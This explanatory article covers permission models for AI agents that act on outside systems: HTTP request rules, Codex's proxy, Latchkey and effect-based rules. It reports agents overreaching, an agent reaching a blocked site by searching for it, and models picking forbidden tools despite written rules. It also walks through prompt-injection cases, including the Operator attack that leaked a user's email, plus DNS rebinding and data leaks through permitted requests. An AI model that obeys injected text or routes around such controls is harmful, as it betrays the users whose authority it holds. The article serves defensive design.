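# Permission models for AI agents that act on external systems

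## How agents act on outside systems, and what a permission model decides

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop, by calling tools or operating a browser, to complete a user's task. Many of these actions use systems that other organisations run, such as a mail service, a shop or a code repository. They can change external state, meaning data or conditions that those systems hold outside the agent's own workspace, such as an order, a posted comment or an account setting. A permission model is the set of rules and checks that determines which actions are allowed.

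Permission models for ordinary software, such as a phone app, rely on a developer who knows what the app is for, picks the permissions it needs, and ships code that others can inspect. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that with an agent there is no app or app developer, only a task in plain language that may change from one message to the next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give "triage these tickets" as a typical instruction. It expresses a goal, and the model infers the operations, which nobody has listed beforehand.

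### One step, twice

Agents act on outside systems mostly by sending requests over HTTP, the protocol of the web. MDN's *A typical HTTP session* divides a request into three blocks: a first line with the method (a verb such as GET or POST) and the path of the thing requested, header lines with information about the request, and an optional body of data. A GET request should only retrieve data, and the web standard classes it as a "safe" method, while a POST request sends data so that the server may change its state. Parameters, the details that vary from one request to the next, go in the address or the body. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines HTTP as stateless, meaning that each request can be understood without reference to any other. A server that needs to know whose authority is behind a request must therefore find the evidence in the request itself.

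Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Alice by email that a report is ready. In the first version the agent has a tool named "send_email". The developer's application has given the model a list of such tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments in JSON, a structured text format, and there its part ends. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, the application must execute the call and return the result, after which the model continues or stops. In that guide "send_email" takes two arguments, "to" and "body". If the user's mail is with Gmail, the application's code would turn the call into roughly this request, following Google's *Create and send email messages*:

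```
POST /gmail/v1/users/me/messages/send HTTP/1.1
Host: gmail.googleapis.com
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"raw": "VG86IGFsaWNlQGV4YW1wbGUuY29t..."}
```

The "me" in the path stands for whichever user the access token belongs to, so the token, not the URL, identifies the mailbox. The application obtained the token earlier through OAuth, the standard that lets a user give an application access to part of an account. It is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. The body has a single field containing the whole message, including its headers, encoded as one string. The characters shown above decode to "To: alice@example.com".

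In the second version the agent has no mail tool and works in a browser where the user is already signed in. It receives a screenshot and returns a gesture. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool* the gesture might be "left_click" with the coordinates 512 and 742, counted in pixels from the top left of the screenshot; Google's *Computer Use* describes the same kind of output. The application performs the click. The browser works out what lies at that point, and if it is the Send button of a form, a request goes out. On an invented webmail site it might look like this:

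```
POST /compose/send HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example
Cookie: session=7f3a91c2
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

to=alice%40example.com&subject=Report&text=Ready%20for%20review
```

The browser, not the model, assembled this request. The page's form set the method and address, the fields hold what the agent typed in earlier steps, and the browser added the cookie automatically. The cookie is a session identifier, a meaningless string that the server uses to look up who signed in. It normally gives access to everything the user can do on the site. An agent that works this way has session authority, which means it acts through a browser where the user has already logged in, or with credentials from such a login.

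Web engineers knew the weakness of this arrangement long before agents existed. *Cookies* (2026), the current draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force's cookie standard, calls cookies a form of "ambient authority". They separate designation (the address, which determines what a request acts on) from authorization (the cookie, which makes the server accept it). A hostile page can supply the address, and the victim's browser will attach the cookie. A browsing agent makes this weakness worse because text on a page can now influence which button the agent clicks.

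### Why a click carries less meaning than a tool call

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CELLMATE*, a design for confining browser agents, that the same click function can open an email or delete it, depending on where the click lands. A rule based on screen coordinates would not work, because the same point means something else on another site, after a scroll, or at another screen resolution. Rules about coarser browser actions work little better. When Meng and colleagues barred an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, it reached the site by running a search and clicking the result. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for this mismatch between the effects a rule is meant to control and the browser actions that can be checked.

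A call to `send_email` is much easier to check than a click because a developer wrote the tool for one purpose and labelled its arguments. A program can enforce a rule that emails go only to Alice by comparing the `to` argument with her address. But the label is only the developer's description, and nothing forces the code to match it. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. Some tools are also as general as a click. If a tool runs shell commands, you can't tell from its name what a given command will do.

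At the level of the web request, a click can be easier to check than a tool call. In the two examples above, the click produced a request with the recipient in a readable form field, while the tool call produced one with the recipient inside an encoded string. Anyone can decode the string, but a rule that only searches request bodies for an email address would catch the first message and miss the second. Meng and colleagues build on requests that are readable in this way. On GitLab, a code-hosting site, a POST request to the path that ends in "ssh_keys" adds a login key to the user's account, whatever clicks produced it.

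### The parts of a permission decision

Access-control research has long described a decision by its subject, object, action and environment. For an agent, these are who acts, on which resource, with which operation and under what conditions. A permission model must also specify where the check takes place.

The "who" in a permission decision is hard to identify because several parties take part in one action. In the email example, the user made the request, the model chose the call, the application holds the token, and the mail service receives the call. A larger system may add sub-agents that the first agent starts for parts of the task. Authentication establishes the identity of one of these parties, while authorization determines whether this action is allowed. Surapani and colleagues stress that successful authentication does not settle authorization. The resource is the user's mailbox,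 but Alice's address also matters because sending discloses something to her. Conditions cover time, amount, content and what has already happened, which is easy to forget. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items, one more than the original authority allowed.

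Four words recur in this literature, and Zhou and Zhang keep them apart:

- **Authority** is the full range of resources a party may reach and effects it may produce. The user's authority over a mailbox includes reading, sending and deleting everything in it.
- A **permission** is one unit of policy that allows a specific operation or access, such as sending mail to Alice.
- A **grant** is the part of the user's authority that an agent receives for a task, with its conditions: one message to Alice, about this report, today.
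- An **approval** is an explicit yes from the user or an appointed reviewer, which lets a sensitive operation proceed or enlarges the grant.

The agent's tool list shows which tools the agent can invoke, but it doesn't establish what the agent is permitted to do.

Two old principles of computer security guide how to set an agent's limits. Least privilege means giving an agent only the authority its task needs. Complete mediation means checking every protected operation.

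Christodorescu and colleagues show what least privilege would require when an agent's task is to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent may open that issue and write in the comment box, but it may touch nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. The agent's context is now a poor basis for working out the new policy, because it includes text that strangers may have written. Wiping the agent's memory between tasks is the secure solution, but it discards useful context.

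Least privilege also depends on the plan. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent can prepare a report by processing approved records locally, or by fetching a broader set of data and sending it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task can be done without the extra ones. Trimming permissions to fit the agent's plan will not reveal this. Complete mediation is also difficult, because the first check does not cover the further effects that an agent's action can have in tools, delegated agents and outside services.

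### What the limits have to cover

Some harm originates with the model itself. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. Wrongly assuming that an action failed is as harmful, because an agent may repeat a purchase that went through despite a timeout. Overreach is harder to define because people want agents to take some initiative. An agent asked to summarise one GitLab issue may find that it depends on another and summarise both, which Christodorescu and colleagues consider good service. If the agent had write access and also closed the second issue, that would be overreach.

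Harm can also come from prompt injection, in which an agent reads someone else's text in a page, file or message and wrongly follows it as an instruction. Meng and colleagues analyse a real attack on Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent. The user asked it to look into an issue on GitHub, a public code-hosting site where anyone can post. Text in the issue led the agent to collect the user's private email address from a different site, where the user was signed in, and send it to the attacker. The attack required no sophisticated exploit. Anthropic trains its models to resist such text and runs classifiers over the screenshots they receive, but according to its documentation, in some circumstances Claude still follows commands found in content, against the user's instructions.

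Agents can't refuse all outside instructions because they need some of them, such as tool documentation, which is meant to change what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish legitimate instructions from illegitimate ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but note that an instruction's origin is hard for current systems to assess. Surapani and colleagues treat the whole problem as a failure of authorization, in which the agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. This framing is useful for designing limits because it does not require recognising malicious wording.

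The remaining source of harm is a grant wider than the task. For example, to send mail through Gmail, an application needs any one of four OAuth scopes (named bundles of permissions attached to a token), according to *Method*, Google's reference page for the sending request. The narrowest scope allows only sending, while the broadest opens the entire mailbox. All four will deliver the note to Alice, so a developer who picked the broadest would notice nothing wrong. Even the narrowest does not restrict who receives the mail. Grants can also widen after approval. An agent that someone approved for reading a calendar may later gain a mail tool, which extends what it can do without any change to its own code.

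An agent's permissions limit how much damage a mistake or a prompt injection can do, so narrowing them helps even when nobody can predict the mistake or detect the injection. For example, a rule that allows email only to Alice blocks a message to Bob, whether the model confused two contacts or followed instructions on a hostile web page. It still allows a message to Alice that contains false or confidential content. How much harm remains possible depends on how closely the rule fits the task.

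### Where a check can sit

An enforcement point is a place where something examines a proposed action and can stop it. Five places between the model and the outside system could serve as enforcement points.

| Enforcement point | What a check there can observe | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The task, the conversation, the content of pages and files | What the tool or page will actually send |
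| Tool layer (the application that runs the model's calls) | Tool name and arguments, earlier calls in the task | The effect of a click; what a tool's code does after it starts |
| Browser | Method, address and body of each web request, and the tab it came from | Traffic from other programs; the reason for the request |
| Network proxy (a relay for all outgoing traffic) | Destination of every connection routed through it; contents only if it can decrypt them | The task, and often the page or tool call behind the request |
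| Target system | The account, the full request, the current state of the data | The task, and often whether a person or an agent acted |

The model has the most context but offers the weakest guarantee, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a monitor correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it misses. Training still matters because it reduces how often the outer checks have to act. But a limit that must hold every time needs a deterministic check outside the model to approve or reject the model's proposed actions.

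A check at the tool layer runs before the action happens, which makes it a natural place to ask for approval. A model may return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and another click, so Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to check before each action runs. Checking only once per response could let a whole multistep operation finish after a single confirmation.

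Meng and colleagues put their check in a browser extension that intercepts requests, because any action taken through the page's buttons and links must pass through it before changing anything on the site. The check compares each request with the policy and does not try to trace whether hostile text prompted it. Browsers already keep sites apart by origin (the scheme, host and port of an address), but an agent that reads one tab and types into another can carry data across that boundary. If the agent can also run programs outside the browser, only a network control such as a proxy will catch their traffic, and an encrypted connection may reveal little more to the proxy than the host's name.

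The target system holds facts that no earlier checkpoint has. Only the shop's system can confirm whether the first order went through before the timeout, or what the current price is. But the target system usually has no information about the task the user gave the agent. A request sent with the user's session cookie can look exactly like one from the user. A token carries somewhat more information, but often too little. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob. To prevent that, either the service must receive the restriction on recipients along with the credential, or an earlier check must apply it before the request leaves.

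## Writing rules on request methods, addresses and parameters

A request rule allows or refuses a request based on its method, host, path, parameters or body. A program can apply such a rule the same way every time without a model. But these details are only a partial guide to what the request will do. For example, a GET request is harmless if the receiving site treats it as a request to read, which depends on the site's owner, not the rule's author.

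### What the web standard means by "safe"

*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, section 9.2.1) defines a request method as safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client does not request or expect any change of state on the server. Reasonable use of the method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. Besides GET, the safe methods are HEAD, which retrieves only the headers that a GET would return, OPTIONS, which retrieves a description of what the server supports, and TRACE, which echoes a request back for debugging.

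This definition covers only what the client asks for, so a safe request can have side effects that the server adds. The standard's examples are a server that logs every request, although the log could one day fill the disk, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser. Both requests count as safe because the client did not ask for the effect and is not accountable for it. This is enough to assign blame between a browser and a server, but it is a weaker guarantee for someone limiting an agent, who wants to know whether anything will change.

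Many sites select an action through a parameter in the address, as in the standard's example, "page?do=delete". If the action is unsafe, the site owner must disable it for safe methods. Otherwise any crawler or link checker that sends a GET to every address it finds could delete something. Nobody enforces this rule, and an agent's developer usually can't tell from outside whether a site follows it.

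In 2005 Google's Web Accelerator showed that popular sites had ignored the convention. It fetched linked pages before the user clicked, so that they would load faster. Users of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing. Backpack's maker, 37signals, explained in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on its blog Signal v. Noise, that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on a page, including "delete this". Confirmation prompts didn't stop it, because they were scripts in the page and the accelerator requested the link's address directly. Logins didn't stop it either, because it ran in the user's own browser. eWeek reported that a few users had complained of deleted accounts.

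Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Under the standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve. Willison (2005) replied in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that this phrase, in internet standards, allows exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson, commenting on the 37signals post, argued that many developers had considered a login page reason enough for an exception, because it kept crawlers out. The current standard's "must" is stricter, but it doesn't fix sites built the old way. A browsing agent is in much the same position as the accelerator, because it also follows links automatically in a signed-in browser.

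### QUERY, a new method for reading

Methods can mislead in the other direction too, because developers often use POST for requests that only read. A search with many filters may be too long for an address, so the site puts it in the body of a POST. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) notes that someone who sees such a request can't readily tell that it only reads unless they know the particular server.

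RFC 10008 defines a new method, QUERY, which carries a body as POST does but is safe by definition. It is also idempotent, so a client can repeat a request without changing the intended effect. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the RFC in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), QUERY is the first new standard method since PATCH in 2010.

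QUERY will help permission rules only on sites that adopt it. On those sites, a rule could let an agent run a complicated search without also letting it submit forms. As with GET, "safe" describes what the request is meant to do, and a careless server could still attach a side effect to it. A QUERY body can also carry far more outgoing data than an address, so adding QUERY to an existing read-only rule loosens the rule more than it seems to.

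### Domain and method rules in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a widely documented example of an agent that uses request rules. It reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands, in OpenAI's cloud or on the user's computer.

A Codex cloud task starts with setup scripts, which have full internet access to install what the project needs. Codex then removes any secrets the user configured for the environment and hands control to the agent, which has no internet access by default. Users can change this separately for each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three starting points: an empty list of allowed domains, a preset called "Common dependencies" with about 70 domains that developers often need for downloads, or every domain. Users can add their own entries to the empty list or the preset.

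A separate option limits requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The Chinese edition of the guide, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, listed the same three methods in September 2026, so the option blocks QUERY even though QUERY is now a standard safe method. This is the intended effect of default deny, which blocks a new method until somebody decides to allow it.

OpenAI illustrates the risk with a GitHub issue that asks Codex to run a script. The script sends the text of the latest commit (a saved change to the project) to a server the attacker controls. An allowlist without that server would block the request, and so would the option to restrict request methods, because the script uses POST. That option is somewhat less protective than this example suggests, because a GET request can also carry text out.

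On the user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, and network access is again off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings, one that gives commands network access and one that turns on the proxy that applies the domain rules. Commands stay offline if the user turns on only the proxy, but they get unrestricted access, with no domain filtering, if the user turns on only network access.

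Once both are on, the proxy compares the host in each request with patterns like these:

| Pattern | Hosts it covers |
|---|---|
| `example.com` | That host only |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` |
| `**.example.com` | `example.com` and its subdomains |
| `*` (allow rules only) | Any public host that no rule denies |

With no allow entries, the proxy blocks every external destination. A deny entry always overrides an allow entry. If a user allows `*.example.com` and denies `ads.example.com`, a command can reach `api.example.com` but not `ads.example.com`. The proxy also blocks services on the user's own machine and private network unless the user names one exactly (a wildcard does not count) or changes a separate setting.

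Deny entries also matter when the user approves commands. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the guide to the proxy's source code, describes a hook that can grant network access based on an earlier approval. For example, if the user has already approved all uses of `curl`, a program for sending web requests, Codex can let those commands reach hosts that are missing from the allowlist, but not hosts that are explicitly denied.

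OpenAI (2026) published the settings it uses for its own staff in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. The company allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Its sample file allows `*.openai.com` and a Microsoft login host, and denies `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text.

These rules don't cover everything Codex does. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents a newer format for the local rules that is still in beta, states that they govern commands run in the sandbox, while app connectors, tool servers and browser use have separate controls. Web search is also separate, and by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so an agent whose commands have no network access can still read text from strangers. The new format doesn't combine with the old one. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the old sandbox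 setting, Codex normally follows the old settings and ignores the new profile, including its domain rules.

### Why a method rule requires decryption

A domain rule can work on encrypted traffic because the program must first send the proxy a CONNECT request that gives the host and port. The proxy then opens a tunnel, through which the program and the website agree on encryption keys. After that, the proxy passes along data it can't read. As Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, the method, path and headers of the request to the website are all encrypted. The proxy therefore can't enforce a rule that allows only GET.

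To apply such a rule, the proxy has to be the endpoint of the program's encrypted connection. It answers the program in the website's place with a certificate it issued, then decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. Engineers call this "man in the middle", or MITM, after the attack that works the same way. Programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificates or they will refuse to connect. The proxy also handles passwords and access tokens in readable form, which makes it more sensitive than a proxy that only checks host names.

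Codex's local proxy has a "limited" mode for read-only access. In January 2026, when OpenAI (2026) described the mode, it allowed GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests but blocked encrypted tunnels because they would have bypassed the method check. Most websites use encryption, so the mode was strict but not very useful. In February, OpenAI changed it so that the proxy could decrypt the traffic and check the method. If decryption is off, the proxy still blocks the tunnel, because otherwise the read-only restriction would apply only to unencrypted sites.

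With decryption on, the proxy's rules can also cover a request's method, path, query string and headers. They can't yet cover the body, which OpenAI has reserved for a future release. In one example from OpenAI's source guide, a rule for GitHub's API matches POST and PUT requests to paths that start with `/repos/openai/`. Once a host has such a rule, the proxy refuses any request to that host that matches none of the host's rules, even outside limited mode.

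### A worked example: adding notes without reading them

Latchkey, a tool from the AI company Imbue, applies request rules to an agent's calls to online services. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* (2026) uses the example of Memos, a note-taking program that people run on their own servers. A user wants an agent to research a topic and save its findings as notes. The agent doesn't need to see the user's existing notes, and the user doesn't want it to disturb them.

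Latchkey is meant for services that offer no token scopes, or only scopes too broad for the task. The user writes rules as JSON schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of what data must look like. For Memos, one schema describes every request to the service's address, `memos.example.com`. Another describes the one operation the task needs, creating a note, which the service's documentation lists as a POST to `/api/v1/memos`. The configuration combines the two schemas so that the agent may only create notes in Memos and may not send requests anywhere else.

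A few sample requests show how this differs from a rule that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS:

| Request | Purpose | Imbue's rule | Safe methods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /api/v1/memos` | Add a note | Allowed | Refused |
| `GET /api/v1/memos` | Read existing notes | Refused | Allowed |
| `DELETE /api/v1/memos/42` | Delete a note | Refused | Refused |
| GET to another website | Read a page there | Refused | Allowed, unless a domain rule blocks it |

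The safe-methods rule would let the agent read every private note and stop it from saving its work, which is the opposite of what this task requires. Imbue gives two reasons to withhold read access, which people often treat as a harmless default. The ability to read private or untrusted data is a major part of what attackers exploit in language-model systems, and whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs the model. Since Latchkey's rule also blocks ordinary browsing through the tool, the agent would have to do its research another way, or the user would have to add rules for the sites it needs.

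The rule fixes the operation but doesn't limit how many notes the agent adds or what they contain. An agent could fill the notebook with copies of the same note, and every request would be valid. Limiting the number would require counting earlier requests, because each request looks the same as the last.

Imbue suggests that users could let a model write the rules from the service's documentation, arguing that imperfect rules are better than none. It says Latchkey's permissions are meant to reduce accidents and exposure to untrusted content. The check applies to calls that the agent makes through Latchkey, so an agent that can open its own connections may be able to bypass it. To guard against an actively malicious agent, Imbue recommends running Latchkey as a gateway, with the agent in an isolated sandbox.

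### When the method misdescribes the effect

An agent limited to GET, a supposedly safe method, could still delete data on sites with "delete" links. It could also cause milder effects, which are more common. One person who commented on the 37signals post couldn't use webmail with the accelerator running, because the accelerator kept fetching the sign-out link. Another had built systems in which opening a record to edit it locked the record for everyone else.

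The failure is not visible at the proxy, which records a permitted GET while the server reports success. The evidence, such as a missing page or a locked record, exists only on the target system. A log of only GET requests shows that the agent sent no POST requests, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing changed.

A rule that blocks POST makes the opposite error when a POST request only reads data. This error is easy to notice because the agent's search fails, and in Codex's local proxy the refusal includes a code that identifies the method policy as the cause. With some interfaces it happens constantly. GraphQL is a query language in which the client describes the data it wants in a structured document, and Tirtha, writing about the QUERY method, uses such documents as an example of a read that suits neither GET nor POST. JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions on another computer,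 puts the function's name in the body, so its calls normally travel over the web as POST. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, also uses JSON-RPC messages, so a method rule treats a tool call that looks up a customer the same as one that deletes the customer.

Adding a path to the rule doesn't solve this, because these interfaces often use a single address for everything. The administrator can block the address, which breaks the reads, or allow POST to it, which also allows the writes. Administrators may be tempted to allow POST when a task keeps failing for no visible reason. A better rule would examine the request body, which contains the operation's name, but Codex's path rules don't yet do that. Meng and colleagues' CELLMATE goes further and maps each kind of request to the action it performs.

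Rules on parameters and bodies are reliable only if they interpret a request exactly as the server will. For example, a plain text search would miss the recipient in the encoded Gmail message. Reschke and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch in caches, which store copies of earlier answers. A cache that simplifies a QUERY body differently from the server may treat two different queries as the same and return the wrong answer. Similarly, a permission check may approve a request that the server interprets differently.

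### When permitted requests carry data or hostile text

GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests can send information as well as fetch it, because the server receives the whole address, including any text in the path or parameters. If an injected instruction leads an agent to request an address containing private text, the receiving site gets that text even if it replies with an error. Reschke and colleagues add that addresses are more likely than request bodies to be logged and may also be saved in bookmarks, so private data in an address can spread further than intended.

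A method rule does not prevent this leak, but a domain allowlist limits who can receive it. As another defence, Chrome's agent checks addresses that the model has written itself. In a log that keeps full addresses, the leak might appear as an unusually long parameter or one that contains text from a private file. Codex's network audit events would not show it. They record the host, method and decision, but OpenAI deliberately leaves out the full address, path and query. This protects users whose addresses contain private data, but it also removes the evidence an investigator would look for.

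Domain rules work poorly for sites where members of the public can publish. Codex's "Common dependencies" list includes three such sites, github.com, gitlab.com and sourceforge.net. Developers need them to download code, but OpenAI's own example of prompt injection begins with a GitHub issue, so the hostile text comes from a domain on the preset list. Data can also leak through an allowed site if the agent can write to a place there that the attacker reads. OpenAI acknowledges that domain rules don't determine "whether an allowed destination is trustworthy", and adds that wildcard rules stay broad.

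In the logs, such a request looks like a routine, allowed connection to a well-known code host. Alerts don't help much either. GitHub's Copilot coding agent adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review a proposed code change, when its firewall blocks a request, so a request to a permitted host triggers no warning. Path rules can limit which parts of a host the agent can reach, as in OpenAI's example that matches one organisation's repositories, but they take more upkeep and require the proxy to decrypt the traffic.

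### When traffic doesn't fit the rule

Some programs ignore the proxy setting and try to connect directly. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer had turned on internet access, but tests that called a financial service failed with an error meaning that the network was unreachable. Another user replied that requests from Node, a system for running JavaScript, had to be configured to use the proxy. When the local proxy itself refuses a request, it returns the error code 403 and a reason, such as a missing allowlist entry. The difference between these errors helps someone decide whether to fix the rule or the program. The sandbox correctly blocked the direct route, since programs could otherwise bypass the proxy's limits.

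WebSocket connections are harder to control because they stay open. A chat service or shared document may use one to send messages in both directions for hours. The connection usually begins with a GET request, but the messages that follow have no method or path. OpenAI notes that WebSocket programs typically use encrypted tunnels, and that Codex checks each tunnel's host against its allow and deny lists. A host check can block the whole connection, but it can't distinguish a message that loads a document from one that edits it. An administrator would see one permitted connection in the log, however many changes the agent made through it.

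The last weakness is that a rule names a host, such as `example.com`, but the connection goes to a numerical address, which the domain name system (DNS) supplies. Whoever controls the domain can change that address. In an attack known as DNS rebinding, a permitted name leads to a harmless public address when the proxy checks it, then to a machine on the user's private network when the connection opens.

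Codex looks up each host before allowing it, and refuses names that resolve to private addresses or that it can't resolve in time. When DNS is slow, this can block a legitimate site, which the user would see as an occasional unexplained refusal. A successful rebinding would be much harder to spot, because the proxy's log would show an approved host, and only a firewall or the internal machine would record where the connection went. OpenAI calls its check "best-effort" and says it doesn't eliminate the risk. Eliminating it would require the connection to use the same IP address that the proxy checked. OpenAI recommends that anyone who expects hostile DNS also enforce the limits at a lower layer of the network.

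## Forbidding actions that change outside state

An effect rule limits an agent by the result of an action, regardless of which click or request produces it. A simple example is "do not change anything on an outside system". Someone who asks an agent to compare hotel prices can add that sentence without knowing which HTTP methods the booking sites use. The rule forbids deleting a page, whether through a GET link or a DELETE request, but permits a search sent by POST. It also covers ways of making changes that nobody anticipated when writing it, such as a tool that a developer adds later.

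A rule about the request itself is easy to check because the request contains the facts needed. A rule about an action's effects is harder to check because the effects must be predicted before the action runs. Usually the prediction comes from the agent's own model, which is given the rule as an instruction, or from a program that relies on a label attached to the tool. Some applications use a second model instead. All of these methods require someone to decide first what counts as a change.

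### What counts as a change

Published definitions differ a good deal. The strictest is in the Model Context Protocol's reference page *Class ToolAnnotations*, where a read-only tool has no side effects beyond using computing resources and doesn't create, update or delete data "in any system". The HTTP standard is more lenient because it covers only the changes that the client requests. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the loosest test, which classes a tool as destructive rather than harmless if it has an effect outside the conversation that is hard to undo. This defines destruction, not change, but many people who write "change nothing" probably mean something close to it.

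Applied literally, the definitions sort six common actions like this:

| Action | No data created, updated or deleted | No change that the client requests | Nothing that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page when the site logs visits | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Saving a draft | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Putting an item in a basket | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Searching through a form | Refused if the site stores the search | Allowed | Allowed |
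| Renaming a project | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Sending a message to a person | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Most web servers log visits, so a literal ban on creating data would stop an agent from reading most websites. A workable rule has to exempt these logs, but it isn't obvious what else it should exempt. For example, an agent that opens an email only to read it may also mark it as read and trigger a receipt telling the sender it was opened.

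Saving a draft changes data on the mail server, and many email editors save drafts automatically while the agent types. A rule against saving drafts would stop the agent from preparing an email for the user to check and send, which is often the safest way to divide the work. Unlike an email draft, a draft in a shared document may be visible to colleagues immediately.

*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, uses a shopping basket to show how a server can keep data between calls. One tool creates the basket and returns an identifier, and another adds items to it. The server stores the contents, perhaps until 24 hours pass without activity. The basket is outside state, but it doesn't commit the user to buying anything and it expires on its own. If a ticket site reserves the seats in a customer's basket, though, adding a seat stops other customers from buying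 it while it is there.

A ban on changes clearly permits a form that only searches, even if the form uses POST, because submitting it isn't a request to change anything. But the site still receives the search text. An agent that types the name of a confidential project into a public search engine discloses that name without changing anything the user cares about. Preventing this requires a separate rule about disclosure.

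Even careful readers disagree about whether reversible edits are destructive. Yao and colleagues had two language models classify 366 tools, giving both access to the source code. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of the tools, and on what kind of confirmation it required for 95%. Kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for destructiveness and 0.93 for confirmation. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools and felt sure about 56. They disagreed with the models' final label on five of those 56, including a tool for renaming a project. In all five cases, the models had called the action destructive, while the people considered it reversible or harmless.

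Reversing an action may also fail to reverse its consequences. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent that sends an offer to a supplier and later withdraws it. If the supplier has already acted on the offer, the withdrawal doesn't undo that. They argue for examining the effects that remain after the whole task has ended. In another example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. A check on single calls would pass both bookings because each is within the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent then cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

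All three definitions rule out sending a message to a person, but the sources differ on whether it is destructive. The Model Context Protocol classifies actions that only add something as non-destructive, which includes sending a message. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because the sender can't make the recipient forget it. A developer can therefore correctly label an email tool "non-destructive" under the protocol's definition, and an application that asks for approval only before using destructive tools would then let the agent send email without asking.

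A useful effect rule usually lists the effects it forbids. "Place no orders, send nothing to anyone and delete nothing, but drafts and baskets are fine" is less ambiguous than "change nothing", though some cases remain unclear, such as whether scheduling a message for tomorrow counts as sending it.

### An instruction to the model

The easiest way to forbid actions that change outside state is to write the rule into the model's instructions. The model has the task and the page as input, so it can distinguish a Search button from a Buy button without a developer listing either. But if the model misclassifies an action's effect or fails to follow the rule, the instruction alone won't stop the action.

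*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well models follow a written rule when a task gives them a reason to break it. The rule named tools, not effects, which should make it easier to follow, since the model only had to compare a name with a list. Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. Each of 200 handwritten tasks gave an agent authority over one domain but made a request that suited a tool from another. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to issue an urgent $5,000 refund.

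The tasks came in four groups of 50. Some asked for the forbidden operation outright, some implied it, some claimed authority to override the limits, and some led up to it with an innocent first request. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, and the settings forced it to choose one. Uppala counted the share of the 200 tasks in which the model selected a tool from the forbidden domain:

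| Model | No rule stated | Permitted tools listed in the prompt, all others forbidden | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The first column measures how strongly the tasks led models to use the tools when no rule forbade it, so it doesn't measure disobedience. The paper's abstract attributes these figures to models "explicitly instructed not to" use the tools, but its results report them for the condition without guidance. The same discrepancy affects the abstract's most striking figure, a 96% rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 when the user claimed special authority. That rate was 22% when the prompt included the list.

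The second column shows the results with a written rule, which reduced forbidden choices in every model but eliminated them in none. Llama's fell from 132 tasks to 8, Haiku's from 137 to 23, and Qwen's from 97 to 74. All three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the rule, so newer models or better prompts may do better, but an operator would have to test each model to find out.

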